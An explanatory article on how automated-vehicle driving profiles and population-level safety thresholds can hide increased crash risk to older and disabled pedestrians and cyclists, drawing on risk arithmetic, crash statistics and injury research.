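# How automated driving distributes risk to older and disabled road users, and what population-level safety thresholds miss

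## What are a driving profile and a population-level risk threshold?

In an automated vehicle, a computer does all the driving for at least part of a journey, and no human is expected to watch the road. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. They share the streets with many people who never ride in them, including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and wheelchair users, whom specialists call vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body around them. Vulnerable road users include older people (aged 65 or over in most road statistics) and disabled people. The danger an automated vehicle poses to a person on the street depends partly on how its makers have set it to drive. The vehicle may drive there only if it is judged safe enough, and that judgement often rests on the harm to all road users taken together.

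In an invented but ordinary example, a woman of 80 with a walking frame steps off the kerb to cross a two-lane street, seven metres wide, with no signals. An automated vehicle in the far lane is 80 metres away, approaching at 25 mph. At that speed, it would reach her path in a little over seven seconds. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second would reach the opposite kerb in just under six seconds, before the vehicle arrived. She walks at 0.8 metres a second and needs almost nine seconds. If the vehicle keeps its speed, she will be in the middle of its lane when it gets there.

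### How the vehicle drives, and what its makers can set

The vehicle handles the crossing in four steps, which it repeats many times a second. First it perceives the street, using software to turn measurements from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a model that includes a person's position and speed. Next it predicts where she will be over the coming seconds. Then the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, decides whether to carry on, slow down or stop. Finally the vehicle carries out that decision through its brakes and steering.

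A mistake early in the chain affects every later step. If the prediction software assumes an ordinary walking pace for someone who walks slowly, it forecasts an empty lane, and the planner may not brake. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024), a safety engineer and a law professor, describe a driverless taxi that followed a long articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its back half and drove into it. They add that some uncertainty is unavoidable, since sensors have a limited range and parked cars or street furniture can hide people.

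Even with perfect perception and prediction, the planner needs a set of values that specifies how cautiously to drive. This set is called the driving profile.

| Setting | What it changes for a person outside the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Speed | How far the vehicle travels before it can stop, and how hard it hits if it cannot |
| Following distance | How much time the vehicle has if a cyclist ahead brakes or falls |
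| Side clearance | How much room a cyclist or wheelchair user has to wobble or swerve as the vehicle passes |
| Accepted gap | How small a space between people or vehicles the vehicle will turn or pull out into |
| Yielding | For whom the vehicle gives way, how early, and whether it waits until the person has left the road or only its own lane |
| Braking | Whether the vehicle slows early and gently or late and hard |

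The braking setting can make a large difference even when no crash occurs. To stop just short of the woman from 25 mph, a vehicle that begins braking three seconds away must slow by about 1.9 metres per second every second. One that waits until it is 1.5 seconds away must brake twice as hard. Both may stop in time, but the second has less spare braking capacity if the road is wet or its estimate of her position is wrong, and she has less reason to trust that it will stop.

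Some of these values appear in regulations and recalls. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), German rules require a time to collision (the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction) of more than three seconds at intersections, though a manufacturer may deviate if it carries out a systematic safety evaluation. In the United States, one maker had to recall a driving automation system that was working as designed, because the company had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

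A vehicle that stopped for every doubt would hardly move, so makers do not set everything to maximum caution. Nolte and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between physical safety and mobility that every developer must make. A profile therefore contains decisions about how much danger and delay to accept and who will bear them.

### Risk, exposure and what to divide by

Engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A vehicle that fails to slow properly is a hazard, but it puts no pedestrian at risk on an empty road. Exposure is how often members of a group meet the vehicles in question, counted for example in crossings or in miles walked. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, put the pieces together in a calculation. For each type of situation, they multiply the exposure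 by the probability of a crash in that situation and by the severity of its consequences. They then add up the products:

risk = sum over situations of (exposure × crash probability × severity)

The sum covers the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its makers designed it to drive itself. The exposures come from recorded traffic, and the crash probabilities and injuries from computer simulations.

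The same danger can look larger or smaller depending on the denominator used to measure it. Suppose a fleet injures five pedestrians in ten million miles of city driving, a rate of 0.5 per million miles. If the company then adds ten million motorway miles and meets no pedestrians there, its rate falls to 0.25, even though crossing the street is no safer. Risk per mile is convenient because companies can count miles, but it combines how safely the vehicle behaves around pedestrians with how often it meets them.

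Risk per encounter removes that mixture by dividing harm by the number of encounters. Risk per person per year also depends on how often a pedestrian encounters vehicles. Suppose one person crosses in front of automated vehicles 1,000 times a year, with a one in ten million chance of injury each time, and another crosses 200 times, with a three in ten million chance. The second person's annual risk is lower (6 in 100,000 against 10 in 100,000), yet each crossing is three times as dangerous. Someone who has stopped going out altogether has an annual risk near zero even if the street outside is dangerous. Risk per encounter is usually the most informative figure for judging a driving profile, while annual risk is the most informative for judging the burden on a person's life.

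### What counts as safe enough

A population-level threshold is a limit on the total or average risk across all road users. Some safety standards for automated vehicles take other forms. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to argue that an automated vehicle is safe, separates "global" acceptance criteria, which engineers check with statistics on the system's overall performance, from "scenario-based" criteria, which they check one situation at a time.

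The best-known global criterion is positive risk balance, the requirement that automated driving cause less total harm than comparable human driving. It comes from the ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry, whose second rule, published in 2017, made licensing conditional on "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The rule leaves the size of the improvement open. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites widely different answers. Kalra and Groves popularized deployment at a 10% improvement, while Liu and colleagues found that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only a hundredfold improvement. Under any of these margins, the woman's crossing counts as one encounter among millions, so a vehicle that yields badly to slow walkers can pass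 if it prevents enough harm elsewhere.

"Globally at least as good", known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, also applies to total risk. It was developed in French railway engineering and compares a new system with the existing one it replaces or joins. "Globally" means that the new system may do worse in one respect if it makes up for it in another. For automated vehicles, the existing system is mostly human driving, so GAMAB is close to positive risk balance.

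Absence of unreasonable risk, at least in the engineering standards, instead concerns individual hazards. ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in vehicle electronics, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Koopman and Widen explain that, in practice, carmakers list the hazards, analyse each one and reduce its risk until it is no longer unreasonable. The standard does not explicitly require them to add the remaining risks together. A companion standard, ISO 21448, extends the method to hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a sensor that performs poorly at dusk or a specification that omits a kind of road user. At the crossing, an engineer following this approach would list "vehicle proceeds while a slow pedestrian is still in its lane" as a separate hazard and address it regardless of the total risk,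 but only if somebody had thought of slow pedestrians.

A standard's wording does not always show how it measures risk. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and recommends summing the risks of the whole vehicle. UN and EU rules use the words "unreasonable risk" but measure it as the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users, compared with a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. This brings a feature-by-feature standard close to a measure of total risk. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, stays closer to single features. It looks for a specific behaviour or defect behind a pattern of harm, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net balance of risk.

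"As low as reasonably practicable" is a standard from British workplace safety law that does not depend on a comparison with human drivers. The operator of a dangerous system must keep reducing a risk until the cost, time and trouble of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test applies to each measure separately, so a good overall record would not excuse leaving out a reasonably practicable one. For example, if braking earlier for slow walkers delays each passenger by a few seconds and prevents even a small number of injuries, a company would struggle to argue that the delay is grossly disproportionate.

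The final standard is based on behaviour, namely what a careful and competent human driver would have done on seeing the woman step off the kerb. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Britain has adopted it in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, alongside a separate aim of improving road safety overall, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The draft principles on which ministers are consulting describe how careful and competent drivers behave, including how they anticipate hazards and interact with other road users, according to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

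The weakness of the behavioural standard is that nobody has yet quantified most of it. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one method, in which expert assessors record their opinions of a human driver's performance and researchers derive acceptable ranges from them. Its proof of concept covers following distance on a highway, which involves much less judgement than deciding how long to wait for a person with a walking frame.

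### Why the human baseline is hard to build

Every threshold that compares automated with human driving needs a human baseline, the rate of harm from human drivers on comparable roads. That baseline depends largely on what counts as comparable. Koopman and Widen give the example of a new automated vehicle on empty city streets in fair weather, compared with a statistically average human who drives a 12-year-old car, sometimes in snow, sometimes at twilight and sometimes drunk. The automated vehicle could have a lower rate of harm in that comparison without driving well.

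They illustrate the size of the problem with Pennsylvania, where they estimate that the most dangerous type of road, state highways that are not interstates, has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a toll motorway. The ratio varies from year to year in the state transport department's figures, published in PennDOT's *2022 Pennsylvania Crash Facts and Statistics* and the 2023 and 2024 editions.

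| Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnpike | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Interstate highways | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Local roads | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Other state highways | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.53 |

The death rate on the other state highways was a little over three times the Turnpike's in 2022 and roughly six times in the next two years. Only 16 to 24 people died on the Turnpike each year, so a few crashes can shift its rate. Over the three years combined, the ratio was 4.9, which supports the fivefold figure as a rough guide. A difference that large could cancel out the safety margins under discussion, because a vehicle confined to motorways could have a death rate well below the state average and still do worse than human drivers on motorways.

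Vehicle age has a smaller effect, but it can change the result when a comparison is close. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports insurance claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Claims for bodily injury were 92% below those of the overall driving population and 90% below those of people driving recent models with modern driver assistance. Waymo does far better than both groups, but the two percentages imply that human drivers in newer cars generate roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general. An automated vehicle only 15% better than the general population would therefore be worse than a human in a new car. Koopman and Widen call a related effect a risk subsidy. Automatic emergency braking makes the vehicle safer and the computer driver makes it somewhat more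 dangerous, but a comparison with an older fleet shows only the net gain.

The effect of weather on a baseline depends on whether one counts crashes or deaths. In Pennsylvania in 2024, 5.9% of crashes but 2.6% of traffic deaths happened in snow, sleet or freezing rain. If a company keeps its vehicles off the road in snow, the baseline should also exclude human drivers' crashes in snow and the miles they drove in it.

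Alcohol makes a larger difference. PennDOT's *2021 Pennsylvania Crash Facts and Statistics* reports that alcohol-related crashes made up about 8% of crashes and accounted for 25% of deaths. Excluding them would lower the baseline death rate by up to a quarter, and a vehicle 20% safer than the average driver could then fail the threshold. Whether to exclude them is a policy choice about which drivers the vehicle should have to match. The exclusion is also easy to get wrong, because PennDOT's category includes crashes in which only a pedestrian had been drinking. Of the 53 pedestrians who died in alcohol-related crashes that year, 45 had been drinking. Removing the whole category to get a baseline of sober drivers would also remove crashes in which a sober driver killed a pedestrian, and those belong in the comparison.

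The records on the two sides do not match either. American operators must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, but only a few publish their mileage, and crash counts are of little use for comparing risk without it. The order also covers collisions far too minor for a police report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to reconcile the two sets of records and found that even towing is a poor sign of severity. In 791 of the reported crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, because fleet operators collect any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. About half of the driverless crashes also involved a vehicle with no passenger to injure. Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone,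 and that part of the difference does not mean pedestrians are any safer.

The last difficulty is accounting for who the victims are. In Pennsylvania in 2024, crashes that struck someone outside a motor vehicle made up about 4% of all crashes but nearly 17% of deaths, so a baseline built on crash counts gives these people far less weight than one built on deaths. There were 188 such deaths, or one for every 530 million miles driven, and any baseline for older or disabled pedestrians alone must rest on even fewer. The state's main table of crash types cannot be used to build this baseline because, since 2023, it has grouped wheelchair users with pedestrians, cyclists, people on scooters and the occupants of horse-drawn buggies in a single "hit non-motorist" row.

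## How can total risk fall while older and disabled people are put at more risk?

A total can fall while one part of it rises, as long as the other parts fall by more. In road safety, the parts are the injuries to different groups of people. Op den Camp and de Gelder's calculation, which adds up risk over types of situation, also works group by group. For one group:

expected serious injuries = encounters × probability of collision per encounter × probability of serious injury per collision

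The total is the sum of these products over all groups. Automated driving can change each quantity by different amounts for different groups. A computer that reacts faster than a human driver should hit fewer people who step out suddenly, but if it misjudges slow walkers, it may hit more of them.

### Two invented driving profiles

The numbers in this example are invented. Over 100 million vehicle miles, human drivers seriously injure 100 people. They encounter older or disabled pedestrians and cyclists a million times over that distance and hit ten of them, six of whom are among the 100 seriously injured. An automated fleet could cover the same miles with either of two driving profiles.

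| Serious injuries per 100 million vehicle miles (invented) | Human drivers | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants and others | 80 | 40 | 46 |
| Younger, non-disabled pedestrians and cyclists | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Older or disabled pedestrians and cyclists | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 58 |
| Older or disabled people's share of the total | 6% | 16% | 9% |

Profile A halves serious injuries to everyone except older and disabled pedestrians and cyclists. The number of people hit in that group rises from ten to 15. Their chance of serious injury in a collision stays at 0.6, so their serious injuries rise by half, from six to nine. Total serious injuries still fall by 44%.

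Profile B slows earlier when someone is crossing slowly. It still hits ten people from the group, but at lower speeds, so five suffer serious injuries instead of six. Earlier braking makes vehicle occupants somewhat less safe, perhaps because other drivers run into the back of the vehicle more often. The total still falls by 42%, and no group in the table is worse off than with human drivers.

Anyone who saw only the totals would pick A. A stricter threshold would not help, because if a regulator demanded a cut of at least 43%, A would pass and B would fail. Checking vehicle occupants separately from pedestrians and cyclists would not be enough either, because injuries to pedestrians and cyclists fall from 20 to 16 under A. Only a separate count of older and disabled people shows the rise.

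How far a group's risk can rise while the total still falls depends on how much of the original harm the group suffered:

new total ÷ old total = sum over groups of (share of old total × risk ratio)

A group's risk ratio is its risk per vehicle mile from automated vehicles divided by that from human drivers. For profile A, weighting each group's risk ratio by its share of the risk from human drivers gives a total of 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 1.5 = 0.56, where 1 is the total under human drivers. Because the older and disabled group's share is only 0.06, its risk ratio could reach 8.8 before the total returned to 1, if the other groups' ratios stayed the same.

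We can be sure from the total alone that this group is no worse off only if the total falls to six injuries or fewer, a 94% reduction, because all the remaining injuries could be theirs. The hundredfold improvement that Liu and colleagues found broadly acceptable would meet this threshold, but the four- to fivefold improvement they found tolerable would not.

Early passenger air bags lowered the total risk to front-seat passengers while raising the risk to children. *Passenger air bags can kill children*, a news item from the Medical University of South Carolina, describes a study by Elisa Braver and colleagues of deaths among front-seat passengers in American cars from the 1992 to 1995 model years. In cars with air bags on both sides, 18% fewer of these passengers died in frontal crashes than the researchers expected, yet the bags were killing more children than they saved. For children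 under ten, the risk of dying in a frontal crash was 34% higher. The regulator then relaxed a crash-test requirement so that carmakers could fit less forceful bags, which they did in 1998 and 1999. With the new bags, front-seat passengers under five had a 65% lower risk of dying in a frontal crash than with the old ones, and there was no sign that adults had lost protection. The carmakers had in effect moved from a profile like A to one like B, without B's small increase in risk for everyone else.

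A good safety record for the people inside a vehicle is also weak evidence of safety for the people outside it. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, compared American buses and cars. Bus occupants suffered about 5 injuries per 100 million person-miles, compared with 30 for car occupants. But buses injured 70 people outside the vehicle per 100 million vehicle miles, nearly twice as many as the 36 injured by cars. This is partly because buses travel slowly through dense streets. Per hour of driving, they injured somewhat fewer people outside the vehicle than cars did.

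### Worse off, gaining less, or bearing a larger share

An older pedestrian could correctly make three different complaints about profile A: her group is worse off than before, it has gained less than other people, and it bears a larger share of the remaining harm. Under profile B, only the second and third would be true. Her group is better off than before, but its injuries fall by 17% while those of younger pedestrians and cyclists fall by half, and its share of the harm rises from 6% to 9%.

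A group's share of injuries can rise even if its number of injuries stays the same. Suppose a manufacturer improves only the protection of occupants, and their injuries drop from 80 to 30. Older and disabled people still suffer six injuries, but the total has fallen from 100 to 50, so their share has doubled from 6% to 12%. The share can also fall because more people outside the group are injured. If profile A injured 20 more occupants, the older and disabled share would fall from 16% to 12%, even though no pedestrian would be safer.

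A group's share of injuries can also fall when the group benefits less than some others. If injuries fell from 80 to 72 among occupants, from 14 to 4 among younger pedestrians and cyclists, and from 6 to 4 among older and disabled people, the older and disabled group's injuries would fall by a third, compared with about 71% for younger pedestrians and cyclists. The older and disabled group's share of all injuries would still drop from 6% to 5%, because occupants' injuries would fall by only 10%.

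If total risk falls but one group's risk rises, that group has fared worse than average and its share of the total has grown. But a group's share can also grow when its own risk falls, if it falls by less than average. A rising share is therefore a reason to look more closely, but only a comparison with the group's own risk under human driving can show whether its members are in more danger.

Koopman and Widen use the term "risk transfer" for a rise in harm to one group while total harm falls. They think it matters most for groups that include older people, people with sensory impairments and people with restricted mobility. The term suggests that others became safer because this group was put at more risk, and sometimes that is true. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports simulations in which a vehicle that took on about 8% more risk itself reduced the risk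 to each other road user by between 8% and 22%. Profile A may involve no such exchange, because better protection for occupants and poor prediction of slow walkers could have separate causes. If so, the manufacturer could correct the prediction and keep the protection.

The German ethics code behind positive risk balance sets a standard for total risk, but its opening principle sounds like a promise to each person. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote that principle, that the purpose of automated transport is to improve safety "for all road users". Profile A achieves a positive risk balance but violates this principle if "all" means every group.

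### When people stop going out

The totals in the table hold only if people keep crossing the road as often as before, but they may avoid streets that frighten them. Suppose that under profile A older and disabled people encounter vehicles 600,000 times instead of a million. At 1.5 collisions per 100,000 encounters, the fleet hits nine of them, and on average 5.4 are seriously injured, 10% fewer than with human drivers. The total for A drops to 52.4, so A now appears better than B and appears to harm no group, even though each crossing is 50% more dangerous than with human drivers and people have given up 400,000 crossings.

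In this example, the injury count no longer reflects the rise in danger once encounters fall by more than a third. Goodall points out a similar problem in studies that rank drivers by their crash records without mileage data, because the drivers ranked safest may not be driving at all.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If profile B made streets pleasant enough for the group to cross 30% more often, its injuries would rise from 5 to 6.5, above the human baseline of 6. A regulator who looked only at the number of injuries would penalise a profile that had made each crossing 17% safer and given people back some freedom.

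Traffic growth is different because the pedestrians did not choose it. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that cheap automated rides are likely to increase the miles driven, and that deaths per head of population are ultimately a better measure than deaths per mile. If traffic and encounters both grew by a quarter under profile B, the group would suffer 6.25 injuries over the period in which human drivers caused six. The growth would not change the risk per mile or per crossing, but each person would face slightly more danger over a year than before the vehicles arrived. An evaluator therefore needs the risk per encounter, the number of encounters and some idea of why that number has changed.

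### Koopman and Widen's case against relying on net risk

Koopman and Widen accept that automated vehicles should cause less total harm than human drivers, but they object to treating this as sufficient. They imagine a world in which total deaths halve, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another hypothetical case, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and every remaining death happens because an automated vehicle rolled through a stop sign. They concede that outcomes this specific are unlikely.

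They also quote Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable, even though 900 net lives are saved". Goodall wrote this at the end of a paper that proposes numerical safety targets, as a warning against relying on any single one. Goodall adds that a fall in deaths might not justify a doubling of severe, disabling injuries.

The examples of the school bus and Goodall's pedestrians concern who is harmed. In the stop-sign example, the objection is to how the vehicle behaves, even though pedestrians are ten times safer than before.

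Koopman and Widen also worry about a risk subsidy, in which emergency braking masks a worse driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary fleet injures 100 people, the same fleet with emergency braking would injure 80, and a fleet with both emergency braking and a computer driver injures 90. The automated fleet injures 10% fewer people than the ordinary fleet, but 12.5% more than human drivers would with the same braking system. If the braking mainly prevented injuries to people in cars and the computer driver's additional victims were mainly slow pedestrians, the lower total would hide a transfer of risk from the first group to the second.

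An 11% higher crash rate when early adopters had an automation feature switched on than when they had it off is cited to Goodall as evidence of risk subsidy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Goodall found something else. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) used Tesla's quarterly reports on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a human to supervise it. Before adjustment, cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often than cars using only active safety features such as emergency braking. But drivers used Autopilot mostly on fast roads, where crashes are rarer, and adjusting for road type reduced its advantage to 10% on average. Autopilot did worse in only two of the eleven quarters.

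The 11% comes from a separate adjustment. Tesla owners were concentrated in age groups that crash relatively little, and correcting for this raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%, whether or not Autopilot was on. The study therefore does not show a risk subsidy, though one remains a real possibility. The study also measures harm outside the car poorly, because Tesla counted only crashes that set off an air bag or another active restraint, and hitting a pedestrian often doesn't set off either.

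Koopman and Widen conclude that an acceptably safe automated vehicle must meet several criteria together:

- no more total harm than human drivers cause in comparable conditions with comparable safety equipment;
- as little risk transfer as possible, and no net transfer onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups;
- almost no driving that would count as negligent in a human, plus competent defensive driving;
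- conformity with the industry's own safety standards;
- no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour, or a risk as low as reasonably practicable;
- attention to ethics and equity, including transparency and accountability.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) had already included possible increases in risk to vulnerable road users among the things to consider when setting a target. Koopman and Widen add the requirement that a vehicle satisfy every criterion. Koopman later developed this into a set of constraints, so that a very good result on one cannot make up for failure on another.

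A constraint against making any group worse off works differently from giving some injuries more weight. In the invented example, if each injury to an older or disabled person counts double, profile B has the lower score, 63 against 65 for profile A. But if A cut occupants' injuries to 30, its score would fall to 55, lower than B's, with nine older and disabled people still injured. The constraint excludes both versions of A.

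Meeting the constraint means choosing B, which injures two more people in total than A does. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that avoiding risk transfer may limit the technology's overall safety benefit. Whether to accept these extra injuries to avoid risk transfer is an ethical question.

The strictness of the constraint depends on its wording. Koopman and Widen's version allows no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups, while Koopman's later version forbids only a "substantive" increase in risk to an identifiable group. It also depends on who defines the groups. Suppose one of the six older or disabled people injured by human drivers used a wheelchair, and two of the five injured under profile B did. Injuries fall for the group as a whole but double for wheelchair users, so B fails too if wheelchair users are counted separately.

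### What is arithmetic and what is a prediction about the public

It is arithmetically possible for total harm to fall while a group's risk rises, and for a risk subsidy to mask a worse driver. Koopman gives an example close to real numbers, in which people who ride in automated vehicles face no risk of death while the risk to pedestrians triples. American drivers killed about 7,500 pedestrians in 2022, out of roughly 40,000 road deaths a year. If pedestrian deaths tripled to about 22,600 and every other kind of road death disappeared, the total would still fall by around 44%. Finding out how often real vehicles produce such a pattern would take crash records covering a great deal of mileage.

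Koopman and Widen's case also relies on predictions. They write that risk transfer "seems unlikely to be acceptable to public safety stakeholders" and that avoiding it is "likely a practical requirement", but cite no survey that tested either claim. In the later essay, Koopman imagines road deaths falling from 40,000 to 10,000, with every victim a child hit on a school-zone crossing by a speeding vehicle that had run a red light. Koopman acknowledges "guessing" that the children would dominate the headlines.

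That guess is plausible, but in the example the victims are children and the vehicles are breaking the law. Readers may be reacting to either fact, and might object less strongly if the victims were 80-year-olds and the vehicles had obeyed every rule. The history of air bags has the same limitation, because the pattern of harm that regulators and carmakers acted on, despite the lives saved overall, was harm to children.

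Survey evidence only partly supports the prediction. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked 1,807 people in Germany to choose how far to the left or right an automated car should drive between two other road users. Driving closer to one made a collision with that one more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants steered away from the vehicle with more people in it. They did so even when they imagined themselves inside the automated car and the move raised their own risk, which suggests that people will accept some danger to protect others.

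But they also gave weight to the number of victims, as a net-risk calculation does. With one person in the car on the left and a cyclist on the right, they gave the cyclist only slightly more room, a difference that could be due to chance. They moved closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the car grew.

Opinion also depends on which role people imagine themselves in. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports experiments on unavoidable crashes in which preferences differed strongly depending on whether participants took the part of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants tended to protect themselves, though they gave more weight to saving the larger number as more lives were at stake. People who mostly ride may therefore judge profile A differently from people who mostly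 walk, so a claim about what "the public" will accept needs to specify which group it means.

Neither study asked anyone to choose between A and B. Krügel and Uhl did not ask whether a group may be put in more danger than it faced from human drivers. They also made every collision fatal, so their scenarios left out a cyclist's greater physical vulnerability. The scenarios did not vary anyone's age or disability. Of the participants, 93% had a driving licence and none was older than 69.

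## Why is the same driving more dangerous for an older or disabled person?

Age and disability can raise both the chance that a vehicle hits someone and the harm from the impact, even if the vehicle drives the same way around everyone. The same impact does more harm to a frail person. People who walk more slowly, or see or hear less well, have more of what traffic engineers call conflicts, situations in which two road users will collide unless one changes speed or direction. The evidence below comes from streets with human drivers, so it leaves out any extra errors that automated vehicles make in detecting people or predicting their movements.

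### The same impact does more damage

Tefft's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011) analysed 422 pedestrians aged 15 or over whom drivers hit in six American cities between 1994 and 1998. It estimated that 12% of pedestrians hit at 25 mph die. A 70-year-old hit at any given speed had about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit 10.4 mph faster, although with so few cases the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 mph. The journal version of the study estimated the gap at 11.8 mph. Streetsblog USA's *3 Graphs That Explain Why 20 MPH Should Be the Limit* (2016) reports from the same data that 93% of pedestrians hit at 20 mph survive on average, compared with 87% of 70-year-olds. A 70-year-old's risk of death at that speed is therefore nearly twice the average, which already includes older people.

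Those crashes are now about 30 years old. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) uses 202 more recent crashes, mostly from Michigan, and gives the formula behind its estimates. The table applies that formula to pedestrians of two ages, with the height of the vehicle's front and the pedestrian's sex set to the sample average. A serious injury here means a death or an injury rated at least 3 on the six-point scale that trauma researchers use.

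| Impact speed | Risk of serious injury or death at age 30 | At age 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 km/h (15 mph) | 7% | 23% |
| 32 km/h (20 mph) | 14% | 38% |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 25% | 56% |
| 56 km/h (35 mph) | 59% | 84% |

By this formula, a vehicle hitting the 75-year-old at about 26 km/h would do as much harm as one hitting the 30-year-old at 40 km/h. These percentages are imprecise. The odds of serious injury rose by about 3% with each year of age, but the plausible range is 1% to 6%, which over 45 years compounds to between 1.6 and nearly 14 times the odds. The main reason to trust the general size of the effect is that two sets of crashes, decades apart, produced similar estimates. By the formula, a 70-year-old faces the same risk of serious injury as a 30-year-old at a speed about 8 mph lower. Tefft's figure for severe injury, which used a somewhat stricter definition, was 9.3 mph.

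Road safety researchers often call a speed safe if no more than 10% of the people hit at that speed would be seriously injured. Monfort and Mueller put this speed at 24 km/h for their sample as a whole, but their formula gives about 13 km/h for a 75-year-old. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) put it at 29 km/h for pedestrians and 44 km/h for cyclists in Germany. *Determining Safe Speeds* (Road Safety Foundation, 2025) explains that those figures are for people of the median age in the data, which was 46 for pedestrians and 39 for cyclists. A "safe speed" of this kind is a population-level threshold, and a vehicle travelling at that speed would still have more than a 10% chance of seriously injuring an older person it hit. The Foundation recommends 10 mph (16 km/h) where pedestrians are especially vulnerable, such as around schools and hospitals.

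Weaker bones are part of the reason. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* reports tests in which a small mobility device hit a dummy's lower leg at 11 km/h, giving a 33% chance of a broken shin before any adjustment for age. It then cites fracture risks 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70. Older people may also be more likely to be thrown when a vehicle hits them. In *When Pedestrian Crossings Become Danger Zones* (2025), a hospital study, the impact threw 21 of 28 older patients and 26 of 55 younger ones. Vehicle speeds did not differ significantly between the groups, but the median was somewhat higher for the older patients, and the sample is too small to rule out speed as an explanation. Older age is also linked to longer hospital stays, more time in intensive care and poorer outcomes, according to earlier research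 cited in *Factors associated with the occurrence of injuries requiring hospital transfer*, a study from Kurume in Japan.

In *Road Traffic Crashes in Europe Involving Older Car Occupants, Older Pedestrians*, Wisch, Lerner and colleagues compared people aged 65 or over with those aged 25 to 64. In German crashes, older pedestrians were about ten percentage points more likely to have at least a moderate injury across the range of collision speeds. In Swedish records, 14.6% of injured older pedestrians had a serious leg injury, compared with 5.5% of younger ones. Among injured cyclists, 12.7% of the older group had a serious head injury, compared with 4.3% of the younger group. The Swedish percentages do not account for impact speed, so the gaps between age groups may partly reflect different kinds of crash.

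For cyclists, the risk of serious or fatal injury may begin to rise well before 65. *Relation between speed environment, age and injury outcome*, a study of 77 Swedish crash sites, found that it seemed to rise after the age of 45, and that a large proportion of serious bicycle crashes happened where traffic averaged less than 30 km/h. However, Wisch and colleagues found that injuries in Spanish national data were less often severe among cyclists aged 75 or over. They suggest that people of that age cycle less and ride more carefully.

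Much less is known about disability. None of these studies of impact speed includes it as a variable, and Tefft's data excluded anyone "sitting or lying in the roadway", which may also have excluded wheelchair users. There is reason to expect a wheelchair user to fare worse in the same collision. Monfort and Mueller found that vehicles with taller fronts do more damage, partly because they hit people higher on the body. They left children out of their analysis because a vehicle's height affects a shorter person differently. A seated adult is also closer to the ground, so an ordinary car may hit the chest or head instead of the legs. This is an inference from geometry, and crash data have not yet confirmed it.

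### The same crossing takes longer

The 80-year-old with the walking frame walks at 0.8 metres a second, so she needs 8.8 seconds to cross her seven-metre road. A younger adult walking at a typical 1.3 metres a second needs 5.4 seconds. If a vehicle's software uses the faster pace, adds a one-second margin and times the vehicle to arrive 6.4 seconds after she steps off the kerb, she will still have about 1.9 metres to cross when it arrives.

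*Most older pedestrians are unable to cross the road in time* (Asher, Aresu and colleagues, 2012) used timed walks by 3,145 people aged 65 or over from the Health Survey for England. Men averaged 0.9 metres a second and women 0.8, while British crossing signals assumed 1.2. These were short indoor walks at people's usual pace, and some would hurry if they saw a car coming. In the United States, the national manual on traffic signals lowered its assumed walking speed in 2009 from 4 feet a second to 3.5 (1.07 metres). It advises engineers to consider a lower speed where slower walkers or wheelchair users regularly cross. The Federal Highway Administration has published average speeds of 1.08 metres a second for wheelchair users, 0.8 for people with a cane or crutches and 0.63 for people with a walking frame.

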